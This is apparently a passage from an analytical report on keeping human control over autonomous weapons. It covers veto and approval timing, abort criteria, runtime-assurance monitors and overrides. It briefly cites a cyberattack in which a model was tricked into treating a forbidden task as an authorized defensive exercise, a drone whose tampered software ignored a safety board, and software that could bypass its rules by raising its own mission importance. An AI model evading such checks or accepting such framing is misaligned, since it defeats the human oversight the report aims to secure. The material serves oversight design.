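| Recall | That the mission is no longer worth finishing | "Return" | Breaks off and flies home | Carries on |
| Deactivate | That it is safe for the system to stop working | "Off" | Shuts down, and may fall if it is in the air | Stays active |

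Of the seven ways to intervene, only approval ensures that losing the signal stops an attack. With the other six, the aircraft continues the attack unless someone has given it a separate rule for losing contact.

Pausing requires the least knowledge of any intervention, because an operator needs only a doubt to justify it. This makes it a good first response if the machine can wait safely. A ground vehicle can stop where it is, but a small aeroplane must keep circling, which drains its battery.

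Someone also has to end the pause, and doing so can be dangerous. After a Patriot unit shot down a British Tornado in 2003, the US Army kept its launchers on standby so that the system couldn't fire without a deliberate human step. ARI describes how this safeguard failed in the second shootdown. A tactical director ordered the launchers back to ready status, intending only to prepare them, but the change triggered an automatic engagement. The director either didn't know this would happen or forgot under pressure, so ending a pause should never count as permission to fire.

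Redirecting is a milder intervention, and operators of search robots use it routinely. *Human-Robot Team Performance Compared to Full Robot Autonomy* (Robinson et al., 2022) compared supervised and autonomous robot teams over 16 real search missions. Supervisors could drive a robot by hand, move its waypoints, or change its search area, direction or task. The supervised teams found more objects overall, but both did about equally well in routine conditions. Even in the autonomous missions, operators confirmed the robots' finds because the detection software raised many false alarms.

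Taking manual control seems to be the most complete form of override, and it requires the most from the person. *Identifying and Mitigating the Risks of Cockpit Automation* (Olson, 2001) describes the 1994 crash of an Airbus A300 at Nagoya, Japan. While the crew were trying to land, the copilot accidentally switched on a mode that makes the autopilot climb away from the runway. The crew didn't work out what was wrong or realize that they needed to disconnect the autopilot, and its design at that time didn't let them overpower it by pushing on the controls. The aircraft pitched up almost vertically, stalled and crashed, killing 264 people.

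Even a crew that understands the problem can't always take over. Olson gives the example of landing in very poor visibility, which human pilots can't do, so they have to correct the automation by giving it new instructions. An operator who takes over the armed aircraft seconds before an attack has to learn its height, speed and heading while flying it, so a veto would be simpler and probably safer.

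Recall can mean bringing a machine home or cancelling an order it has not yet carried out. The researcher Burak Oktenli uses it in the second sense in Global Security Review's *Allied Autonomy Is Creating a New Seam in Extended Deterrence* (2026). Oktenli wants allies to tell one another how to stop their systems' pending actions, and to agree on one tested procedure that halts any machine in a combined force. Exercises have shown that the Australian, British and American navies can control one another's uncrewed systems, so sailors who can steer an ally's vessel should also know how to stop it.

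### Approval and veto

*Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026) describes approval as a necessary step in making a decision, and a veto as outside control over a process that otherwise runs without human input. One machine can have both, as in the paper's example of a car that asks the driver to confirm each lane change but picks its own route unless the driver objects. In an emergency, the car brakes too quickly for anyone to object, so a person can influence the braking only by adjusting its sensitivity beforehand.

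An operator may stay silent because they agree, but also because they are busy, confused or out of radio contact. The commander's choice between approval and veto control therefore determines which mistake an overloaded operator will make, since silence leads to missed attacks under approval control and to attacks that nobody has judged under veto control.

The commander should also decide how much a single approval covers. *Guarded Swarms in the Loop* (Borghoff, Bottoni and colleagues, 2026) simulated two drones and a ground vehicle defending a stretch of coast against a small intruding drone. The software sent an interceptor only when it had both a confirmed threat and a supervisor's authorization for the same target, and neither had expired. An authorization lasted 15 seconds, during which the software could reuse it to issue a new mission each time the camera confirmed the threat again.

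In an early version, each mission went to whichever drone was nearest at that moment. One approval therefore sent both drones after the same intruder, and they collided. Borghoff and colleagues fixed the fault by assigning each target only once. An operator who approves an attack on the road should know whether the approval permits one missile or as many as it takes to destroy the vehicle.

### The time a veto needs

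A veto involves five steps. The system has to alert the operator, who must understand the situation and decide. The "no" must then reach the machine and take effect. The veto works only if

*t*(alert) + *t*(understand) + *t*(decide) + *t*(transmit) + *t*(take effect) < *T*,

where *T* is the time between the start of the alert and the moment when nobody can undo the action.

Suppose the aircraft may attack unless the operator objects. It announces each target 12 seconds before launching a missile that nobody can call back.

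| Step | Seconds |
|---|---|
| An alarm gets the operator's attention | 1 |
| The operator understands the picture | 6 |
| The operator decides to object | 3 |
| The "no" travels to the aircraft | 1.5 |
| The aircraft cancels the launch | 1 |
| Total | 12.5 |
| Time available | 12 |

The missile launches half a second before the veto takes effect, so the operator cannot stop it. The army could still describe the aircraft as operator-supervised, because it has a trained operator, a working radio and a veto button.

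A faster radio link that saves one second would bring the total down to 11.5 seconds, but the total would again exceed the 12 seconds available if an operator needed seven seconds instead of six to understand the picture. Designers should therefore test the condition with slow cases as well as typical ones, because the two can differ widely. *How Long Until Your Robot Ignores You?* (2026) measured how long operators' commands took to pass through language models controlling humanoid robots. With GPT-4o-mini the median was 4.4 seconds, but one command in twenty took about 13 seconds or longer, so a veto sent that way would sometimes use up all 12 seconds in transit.

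Delays can also grow during a mission. In one run with Claude Haiku 4.5, the system reprocessed the whole conversation for each command, and the median delay rose from 17.6 seconds early in the session to 85 seconds late in it. A test at the start of a watch would have missed most of that delay. Storing the earlier conversation for reuse brought the median below five seconds.

Increasing the time available may be easier than speeding up the operator. If the missile flies for eight seconds and the operator can order it to turn away during the first six, the window grows from 12 seconds to 18. The missile then needs its own radio link, which the enemy may jam.

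ARI wants Congress to require at least five seconds for a human decision before an autonomous lethal engagement. Commanders could waive the minimum if they notified Congress, and time-critical defences would be exempt. ARI reports that people need at least about three seconds to gain even a basic grasp of a situation, and that extra time helps noticeably up to about seven. The research it cites includes a laboratory study of drivers in automated cars. An operator judging a strange vehicle through a drone's camera may well need longer than a driver looking at a road.

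The proposal's value also depends on which steps the five seconds cover. If they covered all five steps in the example, the alarm, the radio and the cancellation would take 3.5 seconds, leaving the operator 1.5 seconds to think, half of ARI's minimum. To avoid this, the law would have to reserve the five seconds for understanding and deciding, and allow extra time for the other steps. Five seconds would still be too short for the operator in the example, who would need nine.

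### Where the stop takes effect

Even a timely veto fails if the software that receives it doesn't carry it out. Borghoff and colleagues tested this with an automatic safety board on each simulated drone, which vetoed movement when an obstacle came within ten metres. At first, the drone's control software had to enforce the veto. With a tampered version of that software that ignored the board, the drone hit a building at almost five metres per second in all ten runs. The researchers then put a separate gate between the control software and the autopilot. In another ten runs with the same tampered software, the drone stopped about six metres short of the building every time.

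The veto in this test came from a circuit modelled in software, but a human veto has the same weakness. If the targeting program has to carry out the operator's veto, a fault or intrusion in that program can disable both the targeting judgement and the means of correcting it.

When language models flew Ramos Silva and Burke's real aircraft, a safety pilot held a radio kill switch that acted directly on the autopilot, bypassing both the server and the model. The model could also request an emergency stop, but that took at least one exchange with the server, and cutting the motors took two. Ramos Silva and Burke call the model's stop the weakest in the system and didn't rely on it for safety.

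*Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms* (2026) scores a weapon's override at 0 if there is no way to abort, 0.5 if aborting needs a channel that may be unavailable, and 1 if a designated operator can abort at any time. This scale is useful, but the paper then adds the override score to scores for understanding, prediction, time to intervene and later auditing, with illustrative weights of 30% for override and only 10% for time. A weapon that left its operator no time to intervene could therefore still score 0.9 out of 1. The paper should multiply the override and time scores instead, because an operator can't use an override without enough time to act.

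### Experiments on approval and veto

*Human Interaction with Levels of Automation and Decision-Aid Fidelity* (Ruff, Narayanan and Draper, 2002) is the most direct comparison of approval and veto control, though it is more than twenty years old. Twelve people supervised one, two or four simulated drones that were looking for targets, using manual, approval and veto control. The software's advice was always right for some participants and right 95% of the time for others, and they weren't told which advice they were getting.

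Approval control had clear performance advantages over both alternatives, perhaps because it relieved people of routine manual control but still made them look at each proposal before the drones acted. However, twelve people and four drones are a small basis for a general rule. The effects on workload, awareness and trust also varied with the number of drones and the quality of the advice, so approval may lose its advantage when one person has to answer dozens of requests.

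Approval control can also fail when experienced professionals are flying only one aircraft. Olson and Sarter (2001), in *Management by consent in human-machine systems*, asked 30 Boeing 757 pilots to fly eight simulated descents, each with a different hidden conflict, while responding to instructions from air traffic control. Some conflicts came from incompatible goals within an instruction, and others arose when the automation carried out a sound instruction inappropriately. The pilots could refuse or correct what the automation proposed, but they often failed to notice the conflict and let the automation proceed, especially under time pressure.

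They performed worst when the automation carried out a sound instruction badly, and overlooked the most when it did more than they expected. In an example Olson takes from other research, some flight computers delete all the altitude restrictions already entered for the descent when a pilot selects a different runway. Pilots often don't notice, because they check only whether the computer did what they asked.

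An operator might approve an attack on a correctly identified tank on the road without noticing that the software had also chosen a larger missile. Showing the missile type somewhere on the screen may not be enough. In one simulator study that Olson cites, nearly a quarter of the pilots who opened the page they needed to spot an error still missed it because the page was cluttered. A request for approval should highlight anything in the plan that the operator didn't ask for.

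Telling operators to be suspicious may not help much. In *Supporting Coordination in Widely Distributed Cognitive Systems*, Olson (1999) found that pilots who trusted air traffic control highly were worse at detecting conflicts, but low trust in the automation was also associated with poor detection. Olson attributes the missed conflicts mainly to pilots' difficulty in predicting what the automation would do and to its poor feedback, and general distrust would not correct either problem.

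Olson and Sarter didn't test veto control, so their results can't show that it would have been worse than approval. But a pilot who misses a conflict when asked to approve a plan would probably also miss it when given a veto. Under veto control, the plan would also go ahead if the pilot wasn't looking at all.

Closer attention does not help a supervisor if the evidence on the screen is false. Borghoff and colleagues fed their software forged radar, radio and camera reports of a nonexistent drone, and in all 20 runs it declared a confirmed threat. It launched an interceptor in the ten runs where the supervisor authorized one and in none of the ten where the supervisor refused. The supervisor was a program with a preset answer, so the test shows that a refusal prevents a launch but doesn't show whether a person would know to refuse. A person would need a source of information other than the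 software, such as a call to a lookout on the coast.

### Oktenli's authority gap

In a June 2026 article for the Modern War Institute at West Point, Oktenli argues that US policy calls for human judgement, but nothing in the machine guarantees that anyone exercises it before an action is complete. This leaves a gap between the authority a commander holds and the authority a machine exercises in the seconds before anyone can react. In Oktenli's view, if the machine finishes before a person could have stopped it, the commander is responsible for the consequence without having made the decision.

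Oktenli gives two further reasons for the gap. Steps that are each harmless can add up to serious harm, which a check on each step may miss. An enemy may also trick an AI system into treating a forbidden task as permitted. In a cyberattack disclosed in November 2025, attackers did this by telling a model that it was taking part in an authorized defensive exercise.

The claim about ownership is overstated for a captain who has activated a narrow rule against incoming missiles. It is much stronger when a commander accepted a system because a person could veto its actions. If a veto takes 12.5 seconds and only 12 are available, the system is operating with authority that the commander would not have granted without supervision.

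Oktenli's first remedy is to put the authority check outside the AI system, where an enemy can't use arguments to get past it. Borghoff and colleagues added their gate for much the same reason. Oktenli's second remedy is to make the system wait before a high-stakes action and abort if authorization doesn't arrive within a set time. In effect, this replaces veto control with approval control for those actions.

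The third is to require more human involvement when the stakes are higher. A machine might move or collect more sensor data by itself, but a munition would need a person's explicit approval to attack near protected civilian buildings. The machine should also hand the decision to a person when its inputs become less trustworthy. Under this approach, the armed aircraft could move freely along the road but would have to ask the operator before firing each missile.

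Fewer requests should also mean that people read them more carefully. *The Verifiable Action Card* (2026), a design for AI agents that use websites, treats excessive prompting as the typical way human approval fails. It asks for confirmation only before an agent commits to something, and reserves its most prominent warning for the riskiest actions. Routine commitments that the user clearly asked for need only a single tap. A single tap is reasonable for a web form, but it can quickly become a reflex, so it would be a poor way to authorize a missile launch.

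Someone still has to rate the stakes. If the software doesn't recognize a building as a clinic, it will underrate the seriousness of an attack next to it. The safest answer is to require approval for every use of force and use the ratings only for other actions.

Oktenli's remedies are weakest against harm that builds up in small steps. The software could narrow the choice of vehicles without triggering a hold, because each step is reversible and causes no damage. A hold gives the operator time to judge the vehicle in the request but doesn't bring back the ones the software discarded.

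### When waiting loses the engagement

Holding for authorization can prevent an interceptor from launching, as Borghoff and colleagues found in their coastal simulation. They delayed the supervisor's decision by a set time after the first confirmed threat and ran the simulation 20 times for each delay. The interceptor launched in every run with delays of 0, 5 and 10 seconds, but in none with a delay of 20 seconds.

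The cutoff for authorization was about 18.5 seconds, because the camera could see the intruder for about 8.5 seconds and each confirmation stayed valid for ten. After that, the software had no current threat to match with the authorization. Letting confirmations last longer would give the supervisor more time, but the intruder flew at six metres per second, so after ten seconds it could already be 60 metres from its confirmed position.

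Alerting the supervisor earlier might be better. The first sensor detected the intruder about 12 seconds before the software confirmed the threat. A supervisor who started following the intruder then would have had about 30 seconds in all, but earlier alerts would also mean attending to some false alarms.

ARI reports that the Patriot operator in the Tornado shootdown had less than ten seconds between detection and impact. Automated cyber defences choose their responses within milliseconds, though within limits set by people, according to Balsillie Papers' *Governing Machine-speed Cyber Defence*. Oktenli concedes that people may have too little time to intervene, and rejects slowing machines to human speed because an enemy who didn't slow down would gain the advantage. But a hold for human authorization does slow the machine to human speed while it lasts.

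The hold also makes sense only if doing nothing is the safer mistake. That is true on the village road, where the villagers still have their early warning if the attack is cancelled, but not for a ship with a missile approaching, where waiting too long could kill the crew. The stakes are high in both cases, so the commander can't decide how much human involvement to require from the stakes alone. The commander also has to compare the harm from a wrong attack with the harm from a late one, and check whether the five steps fit into the time available.

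If there is time to ask for approval, it is usually worth the delay. If there isn't, but the force can accept missing the target, requiring approval is still the better choice, because the machine holds its fire. The choice is hard when there is no time to ask and a missed target could be fatal. ARI allows for such cases by exempting time-critical defences, but the exemption would probably also cover Patriot, whose shootdowns of friendly aircraft are among ARI's main reasons for wanting a minimum decision time. The crews of such systems have to rely mostly on limits set beforehand and on the machine's own conditions for stopping.

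## Abort criteria: when the machine must stop

When crews have no time to veto an attack, they depend on abort criteria, which are conditions for stopping that someone chose before the mission. Officers have long written these criteria for operations that only people carry out. A human commander can still weigh the situation when a criterion is met, but if software is in control, people must do most of that weighing in advance.

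### Abort criteria in air assaults

In an air assault, helicopters land infantry close to the place they have to seize. Under the U.S. Army's air assault manual, *ATTP 3-18.12* (2011), planners propose abort criteria beforehand and the commander monitors them throughout. Each criterion describes a change at the landing zone or objective that would seriously threaten the mission's success. Planners consider six factors.

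| Factor | What could stop the operation |
|---|---|
| Weather | Cloud or visibility below the minimum anywhere the helicopters will fly, up to an hour after the planned finish |
| Available aircraft | Too few working helicopters to bring in troops as fast as planned |
| Time | A delay that would push the flights from darkness into daylight |
| Essential combat power | Less infantry, artillery or attack helicopters than the planners' minimum |
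| Enemy | Certain units or weapons, especially air defences, near the route or landing zone |
| Importance of the mission | Nothing, because this factor can justify going ahead despite the others |

When an abort criterion is met, the commander decides whether to delay, divert or abort. If there is time to correct the problem, the commander delays. If there isn't, or a delay wouldn't help, the force may divert, for example to another landing zone. The commander aborts only if neither would solve the problem, and even then may abort just one lift (a single trip by the helicopters) and continue the mission. The air assault commander keeps the authority to abort the mission, although a higher headquarters can waive the weather minimum.

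The U.S. Army also tells staff officers to consider how old their information is and warns that "following the checklist does not equal setting the conditions." This warning applies even more to software, which has only the checklist, whereas an officer who has completed it can still sense that something is wrong.

Task Group 7.4's *Mission Abort Criteria* (1954) applied to aircraft supporting Operation Castle, a series of American nuclear tests in the Pacific. Only the task group commander or the deputy could waive the minimum criteria, but any aircraft commander could abort for other valid reasons. The same arrangement would suit most armed machines, because the person who first notices a problem may be a junior operator, and a needless abort usually does less harm than a wrong attack.

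### The terminate-or-ask rule

US policy requires designers to build a simpler version of this choice into weapons. The Department of Defense expects an autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon to complete each engagement within the time, area and other constraints its commander and operator intended. If it can't, it must end the engagement or get more input from the operator before continuing.

The U.S. Department of Defense's original 2012 rule covered only time. A weapon that finished on time but outside its intended area would have complied with that rule, though not necessarily with the rest of the policy. The 2023 version also covers area. Despite the June 2026 memorandum, the Pentagon does not appear to have published a replacement by early December, so the 2023 wording is the latest available.

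A weapon can stop for breaking a constraint only if it can detect the breach, and an aircraft with a wrong position fix can't. The rule also leaves designers to decide what the weapon does while it waits for an answer. The safest reading of the rule is that the weapon holds fire and never treats silence as input. Once a missile has left the aircraft, the engagement can be terminated only if the missile can turn away or disarm.

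The rule applies to a single engagement, not the whole mission, much as an air assault commander can abort one lift. The armed aircraft over the road can therefore abort an attack and keep watching for vehicles.

### From a criterion to a machine rule

If the commander of that aircraft said, "Break off if there are civilians about," a pilot would know roughly what this meant. To follow the same order, software needs a condition it can test, a sensor to test it with, a threshold, an action, a priority relative to its other instructions, and someone with authority to let it resume.

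| Condition | Sensor | Threshold | Action | Precedence | Who lets it resume |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Civilians near the target | Camera | More than a 2% chance, or no clear view | Hold fire and ask | 1 | Operator, for that attack only |
| Position uncertain | Satellite and inertial navigation | Readings differ by 100 metres | Hold fire, keep flying | 2 | Operator, after checking the position |
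| River ahead | Navigation | 200 metres away | Turn back | 3 | Nobody needs to, once it is clear of the river |
| Battery low | Battery meter | Enough to fly home, plus five minutes | Fly home by the shortest route | 4 | Ground crew, after a recharge |
| Watch over | Clock | Six o'clock | Hold fire, fly home | 5 | Commander, with a new order |

The words "or no clear view" matter as much as the number. If fog hides the ground around the target, the camera detects no civilians, and under a badly written rule that would count as evidence that none are there. When the decision is whether to fire, missing information should count as meeting the abort criterion.

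The last column is easy to leave out. *Run-time assurance* is an engineering method for enforcing safety limits, and *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) calls its two ways of resuming normal operation unlatched and latched. An unlatched system resumes as soon as the danger has passed, while a latched one waits until a release condition is met. Turning back from a river can be unlatched, but holding fire should be latched. Otherwise, if a family walked behind a barn and out of the camera's view, the aircraft would resume its attack.

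### Where to set the threshold

The 2% in the table comes from comparing two mistakes. Let *p* be the probability that continuing will cause unacceptable harm, *C*h the cost of that harm, and *C*a the cost of a needless abort. If the aircraft continues, the expected cost is *p* × *C*h. If it aborts, it pays *C*a only when the attack would have been harmless, so the expected cost is (1 − *p*) × *C*a. Aborting is better when

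*p* × *C*h > (1 − *p*) × *C*a,

which rearranges to

*p* > *C*a / (*C*a + *C*h).

Suppose, for illustration, that the commander considers harming civilians 50 times as bad as letting an armoured vehicle go. The threshold is then 1/51, or about 2%. If the commander considered it only five times as bad, the threshold would rise to 1/6, or about 17%.

The U.S. Department of Defense accepts this kind of trade-off. It defines minimising failures as reducing unintended engagements to an acceptable level, and rejects "the lowest possible level of risk by never engaging targets". It gives no number for that level, and the formula can't supply one, so someone still has to decide how much worse one mistake is than the other. Writing that judgment down at least lets a superior or a lawyer challenge it.

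The formula can make a machine stop earlier than the law requires, but it can't justify an attack that the law forbids, however valuable the target. The value of *p* also has to be a real probability, and the software's confidence may not be one, as Devitt's example of the enemy truck showed.

### Why most aborts may be needless

A cautious threshold produces false alarms, and because dangerous cases are usually rare, these can easily outnumber correct alarms. Suppose, again for illustration, that 1% of proposed attacks would cause unacceptable harm, and that a monitor detects 95% of these but also raises the alarm in 5% of harmless cases. Over 10,000 proposed attacks, the results would be as follows.

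| | Harmful if continued | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor aborts | 95 | 495 | 590 |
| Monitor allows the attack | 5 | 9,405 | 9,410 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

Of the 590 aborts, 495 (about 84%) are needless. An operator who saw that many needless aborts might well conclude that the monitor was useless and look for a way to switch it off.

That would be a bad decision by the commander's own values. After an alarm, the probability of harm is 95/590, or 16%, well above the 2% threshold. If a needless abort has a weight of 1 and a harmful attack a weight of 50, the monitor's errors total 745, with 495 from needless aborts and 250 from the five missed dangers. Without the monitor, the 100 harmful attacks would total 5,000. Crews should see these figures in training, because even a monitor that works well can have a high rate of needless aborts.

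Better evidence would still help. If the aircraft had a second, equally good monitor and aborted only when both raised the alarm, needless aborts would fall from 495 to about 25. Missed dangers would rise from 5 to about 10, but the combined penalty for both kinds of error would fall to roughly 512. This works only if the monitors make independent mistakes, and two cameras looking through the same fog will tend to fail together.

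Frequent checking makes a false alarm more likely during an engagement. If a monitor checked every second and had an independent 5% chance of a false alarm each time, it would abort about 95% of attacks within a minute even when there was no reason to stop. Designers therefore need to state the false alarm rate for a whole engagement. They might also require an alarm to persist for a second or two before aborting, if the aircraft has enough time.

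An enemy who learns the criteria may try to trigger them to make the machine stop. The Defense Department requires testers to consider adversaries who adapt and take realistic countermeasures, so tests of an abort rule have to include an enemy who tries to trigger it.

### Runtime assurance, step by step

An abort rule is only as dependable as the software that applies it. If the same complex program chooses an action and checks it, one fault can corrupt both the choice and the check. Runtime assurance assigns the check to a simple, well-tested monitor, which takes over when the machine is about to cross a safety limit. Hobbs and colleagues describe the monitor as a filter between the main controller and the machine.

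Take a supply robot driving towards a collapsed bridge.

1. The main controller, which may be a person or a learned program, proposes an action, such as driving on at the same speed.
2. The monitor works out whether a simple backup, in this case full braking, could still keep the robot safe afterwards.
3. If it could, the monitor passes the proposal on unchanged.
4. If it couldn't, the monitor switches to the backup. Some designs instead make the smallest change to the proposal that keeps the robot safe.
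5. Control returns to the main controller when the release condition allows.

The second step looks ahead because a machine can be doomed before it has broken any limit. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall and moving at 100 miles an hour, which hasn't crashed yet but can't avoid crashing. A robot at distance *d* from the edge that can brake at a rate *a* has to keep its speed *v* low enough that

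*v*² ≤ 2*ad*.

If the robot has 8 metres left and brakes at 1 metre per second squared, its highest safe speed is 4 metres per second. At 5 metres per second it would need 12.5 metres to stop. A rule that triggered braking only at the edge would therefore take effect too late.

Engineers can work out the safe region before the mission, which leaves little to calculate during it but is very hard for complicated machines. Alternatively, the monitor can repeatedly simulate the backup manoeuvre as the machine moves. This handles changing surroundings better, but the predictions become less accurate the further ahead they reach.

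The monitor's main advantage is that it doesn't depend on how the main controller works. Engineers who can't prove much about a neural network may still prove a good deal about a braking rule, and they don't have to repeat the proof each time someone updates the network. But the proof assumes an accurate model of the machine and correct sensor readings. If ice halves the robot's braking, it needs 16 metres to stop from 4 metres per second, and a monitor set for dry ground will brake too late to keep it from going over the edge. Hobbs and colleagues therefore present runtime assurance as a way to increase confidence in a controller, not as a substitute for that confidence.

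### Automatic ground collision avoidance

The best evidence for runtime assurance comes from crewed fighter aircraft. In May 2016 a student pilot in an F-16 lost consciousness over Arizona while turning at nearly nine times the force of gravity. As Hobbs and colleagues recount, the turn became a dive, and the aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. The instructor, flying nearby, ordered a recovery by radio three times, at 12,500, 11,000 and 9,000 feet. Warnings also sounded in the cockpit, but the pilot could not respond.

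At about the time of the third call, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) took over, rolled the aircraft level and pulled up less than 3,000 feet above the ground. A human was the main controller in this case, and the automatic monitor intervened when there was too little time for a human veto to work.

The US Air Force began fitting Auto GCAS to F-16s in September 2014. Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that the system saved two pilots within four months, while two others died in separate crashes into the surface in the last two months of 2014. In *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance*, an undated web page, the Air Force Research Laboratory, which helped develop the system, credits it with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots. The manufacturer, Lockheed Martin, gives 12 aircraft and 13 pilots in *Auto GCAS*. Weber's *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS* (2024) attributes 26% of aircraft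 losses and 75% of F-16 pilot deaths to flying an undamaged aircraft into the ground. The laboratory estimates that the system can prevent 98% of such deaths in the F-16.

The developers have an interest in these figures, but it is hard to explain how a pilot who blacks out in a dive could survive unless the system saved him. Counts of saves leave out needless activations, which matter to pilots who fly low on purpose. Air Combat Command, which runs the US Air Force's fighter units, therefore requires the system to activate only when it has to. The pilot can also override it, according to Defence Blog, a military news site.

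Ground collision is unusually well suited to an abort rule. The ground does not move, everyone agrees that hitting it is bad, a few seconds of unnecessary climbing do little harm, and one simple manoeuvre almost always works. A rule for aborting attacks when civilians are near the target has none of these advantages, except perhaps agreement about the harm. The success of Auto GCAS therefore supports giving a machine the power to prevent a crash, but it is much weaker evidence that a machine can recognise an attack it ought to stop.

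### The X-62A

Engineers used a similar arrangement to let AI fly the X-62A, a two-seat F-16 fighter that the US Air Force Test Pilot School modified to test experimental flight software. If the software exceeds set limits, automatic cutoffs disconnect it and return the aircraft to its ordinary controls and a safety pilot. The pilots on board can also switch the software off.

Machine-learning software first flew the aircraft in December 2022. In April 2024, DARPA and the Air Force announced that it had since flown mock dogfights against a human-piloted F-16, with the two aircraft coming within 2,000 feet of each other at up to 1,200 miles an hour. The teams changed over 100,000 lines of flight-critical software across 21 test flights. Nobody could have certified each version from scratch at that pace, so the programme illustrates why a fixed layer of protection is useful under a controller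 that keeps changing.

The safety pilots never had to use the switch during the dogfights. This is encouraging about the software's flying but is weaker evidence about the switch as a safeguard, because it was never tested in a real emergency. The flights also involved no live weapons, and the limits covered how the aircraft flew, not whom it might attack.

### Protecting the mission as well as the machine

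Most monitors of this kind protect the vehicle. *Auto GCAS* would keep the armed aircraft from hitting a hillside even if the aircraft neglected the road completely. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) proposes a monitor whose checks are closer to the commander's purpose. Before the vehicle carries out a command, the monitor checks whether the vehicle could still reach its checkpoints, stay out of restricted areas and finish within its remaining budget.

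The unarmed aircraft's patrol shows how such a check might work. The villagers need 20 minutes' warning, so the aircraft has to find each vehicle within 5 kilometres of the quarry, while the vehicle is still at least 10 kilometres from the village. Suppose the aircraft leaves the quarry at 60 kilometres an hour, and a vehicle passes the quarry just behind it, going the same way at 30. If the aircraft turns back after *x* kilometres, the two meet 2*x*/3 kilometres from the quarry. They meet within the 5-kilometre limit only if *x* is at most 7.5. The monitor would let the aircraft patrol that far along the road and block any command to go on to the bridge, which is 10 kilometres from the quarry.

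This kind of refusal keeps the machine working on its task, which is often better than an abort. But somebody had to program the monitor with the 20 minutes, the vehicles' speed and the quarry, and an error in any of them would move the turning point.

### When stopping is dangerous

A backup needs to bring the machine to a safe state, where it should be able to remain without breaking a limit. Hobbs and colleagues give three kinds of safe state: a ground vehicle or helicopter can come to rest in a safe place, an aeroplane can fly in a circle, and a spacecraft can enter an orbit that avoids collisions.

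An aeroplane can circle only for a limited time. If the armed aircraft has 30 minutes of battery and needs 12 to fly home and land, with 5 in reserve, it can circle for 13. After that it must leave, so it needs a second abort rule specifying where to go. A ground vehicle can wait much longer, but it should not stop where it would block an essential route, such as the only bridge out of the village.

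Stopping can also expose the people whom the machine was protecting. If the aircraft abandons its patrol, the villagers lose their warning. The threshold formula assumed that an abort does no serious harm, so it needs another term when this isn't true. Let *q* be the probability that stopping itself causes harm as bad as *C*h. Aborting is then better when

*p* > (*C*a + *q* × *C*h) / (*C*a + *C*h).

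With losses of 1 and 50 again, and a 5% chance that stopping causes the harm, the threshold rises from about 2% to about 7%. The commander can often avoid this increase by stopping only part of the mission. If the aircraft holds fire but keeps watching, the villagers still get their warning, so *q* stays near zero and the threshold for stopping the attack stays at about 2%.

A ship's defensive gun has no such option when a missile is coming. If a needless halt would be four times as bad as a mistaken shot, the original formula gives a threshold of 4/5, so the gun should keep firing unless the chance of a mistake exceeds 80%. That may be right during a real attack, but a crew may leave the same threshold in place when no missiles are in the air and a needless halt would do almost no harm. The threshold should therefore change with the threat, and a person should have to decide that the threat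 has changed.

Stopping a mission partway through requires similar care. An air assault commander who aborts the second lift must consider the soldiers from the first, who are already on the ground expecting reinforcements. Drones that stop halfway through clearing a route could likewise leave a convoy in the uncleared part.

### When criteria conflict

Two sound criteria can require incompatible actions. Suppose the armed aircraft's battery runs low while it is at a bend in the river. The shortest route home is 3 kilometres and crosses the river twice. The route that avoids the river is 6 kilometres, but the battery will last for only 4. In the table of rules, the river rule takes precedence over the battery rule, so the aircraft can't fly home. It needs another option, such as landing in an empty field, even though the army may lose it.

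Whether that order of precedence is right depends on why the commander chose the river as a limit. If it marks a border with a neutral country, losing the aircraft is probably better than crossing. If it only separates two friendly units, the aircraft should cross and tell the other unit. Software can't work this out from a line on a map, so planners should record the reason for each limit when they set its precedence.

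They can also look for such conflicts before take-off. Five rules make only ten pairs, so a staff officer could take a few minutes to check whether the machine can obey both rules in each pair and decide what it should do if it can't. Twenty rules make 190 pairs, which is a good reason to have fewer rules or to use a contradiction checker like the one Brutzman and Blais built.

Air assault commanders may go ahead despite an abort criterion when the mission is important enough. The commander of the road mission may sensibly decide to run the battery flat over the quarry if an attack on the village seems imminent, since that risks only an aircraft. But the mission's importance shouldn't override the criterion about civilians. The safest arrangement is to decide before the mission which criteria can be waived, and to let only a named officer waive them, as Task Group 7.4 did. If software could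 raise the importance of its own mission, it could bypass every rule.

### When the intent is out of date

Every criterion so far compares the situation with the order, but sometimes the order itself no longer makes sense. Tan imagines a brigade that launches a drone swarm at a particular enemy tank formation that reconnaissance aircraft spotted 20 minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered to find cover. It is unclear whether the drones may now hunt for them one by one.

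At 30 kilometres an hour, a tank could have gone 10 kilometres in any direction, so the drones would have to search over 300 square kilometres. They would have no sure way to tell the original tanks from others, so they would in effect be attacking any tank they found. But the operator selected a specific group of tanks, and US policy doesn't treat a type of target as a specific group. Tan says such a search would arguably break the link with the operator's judgement, and wants the Pentagon to clarify how the definition applies.

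The terminate-or-ask rule leads to a cautious answer if someone turns "the formation still exists" into a condition the drones can check. If the original group had eight tanks within 500 metres of one another, the commander might require the drones to find at least six that close together before attacking, and otherwise to hold fire and ask. Any threshold would be arbitrary, but setting one makes the commander decide in advance how much the group can change before the order lapses.

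A change of purpose is harder to detect. Suppose the commander allowed attacks only to protect the villagers, and the last of them leave at three o'clock. At four, the armed aircraft detects an armoured vehicle on the road. The vehicle is inside the area, it is before six, and no civilians are near, so every condition in the table permits an attack, even though it would no longer serve its purpose. A pilot who had heard about the evacuation would at least ask before firing. People seldom mention this form of disciplined initiative because it consists of not acting.

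The commander could add a rule that permission to attack ends when the village is empty. The aircraft can't see into the houses, so somebody would have to send word that everyone had left, and they might forget in the confusion of an evacuation. A better default is permission that expires unless the commander renews it. With renewal every 30 minutes, the aircraft could attack for at most half an hour after the commander learned that the village was empty, even if nobody remembered to call it off. Renewal takes some of the commander's attention, and the aircraft may lose its permission at a bad moment if the radio fails. The commander also has to reconsider the purpose each time and not renew out of habit.

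## What the machine may do when it loses contact

Nearly every way of correcting a machine during a mission needs a signal, which an enemy can jam by drowning it out with radio noise. Losing contact is the hardest test of delegation because an enemy has the most reason to jam just before doing something the commander's plan didn't foresee. The commander then can't correct the machine when its orders are most likely to be wrong.

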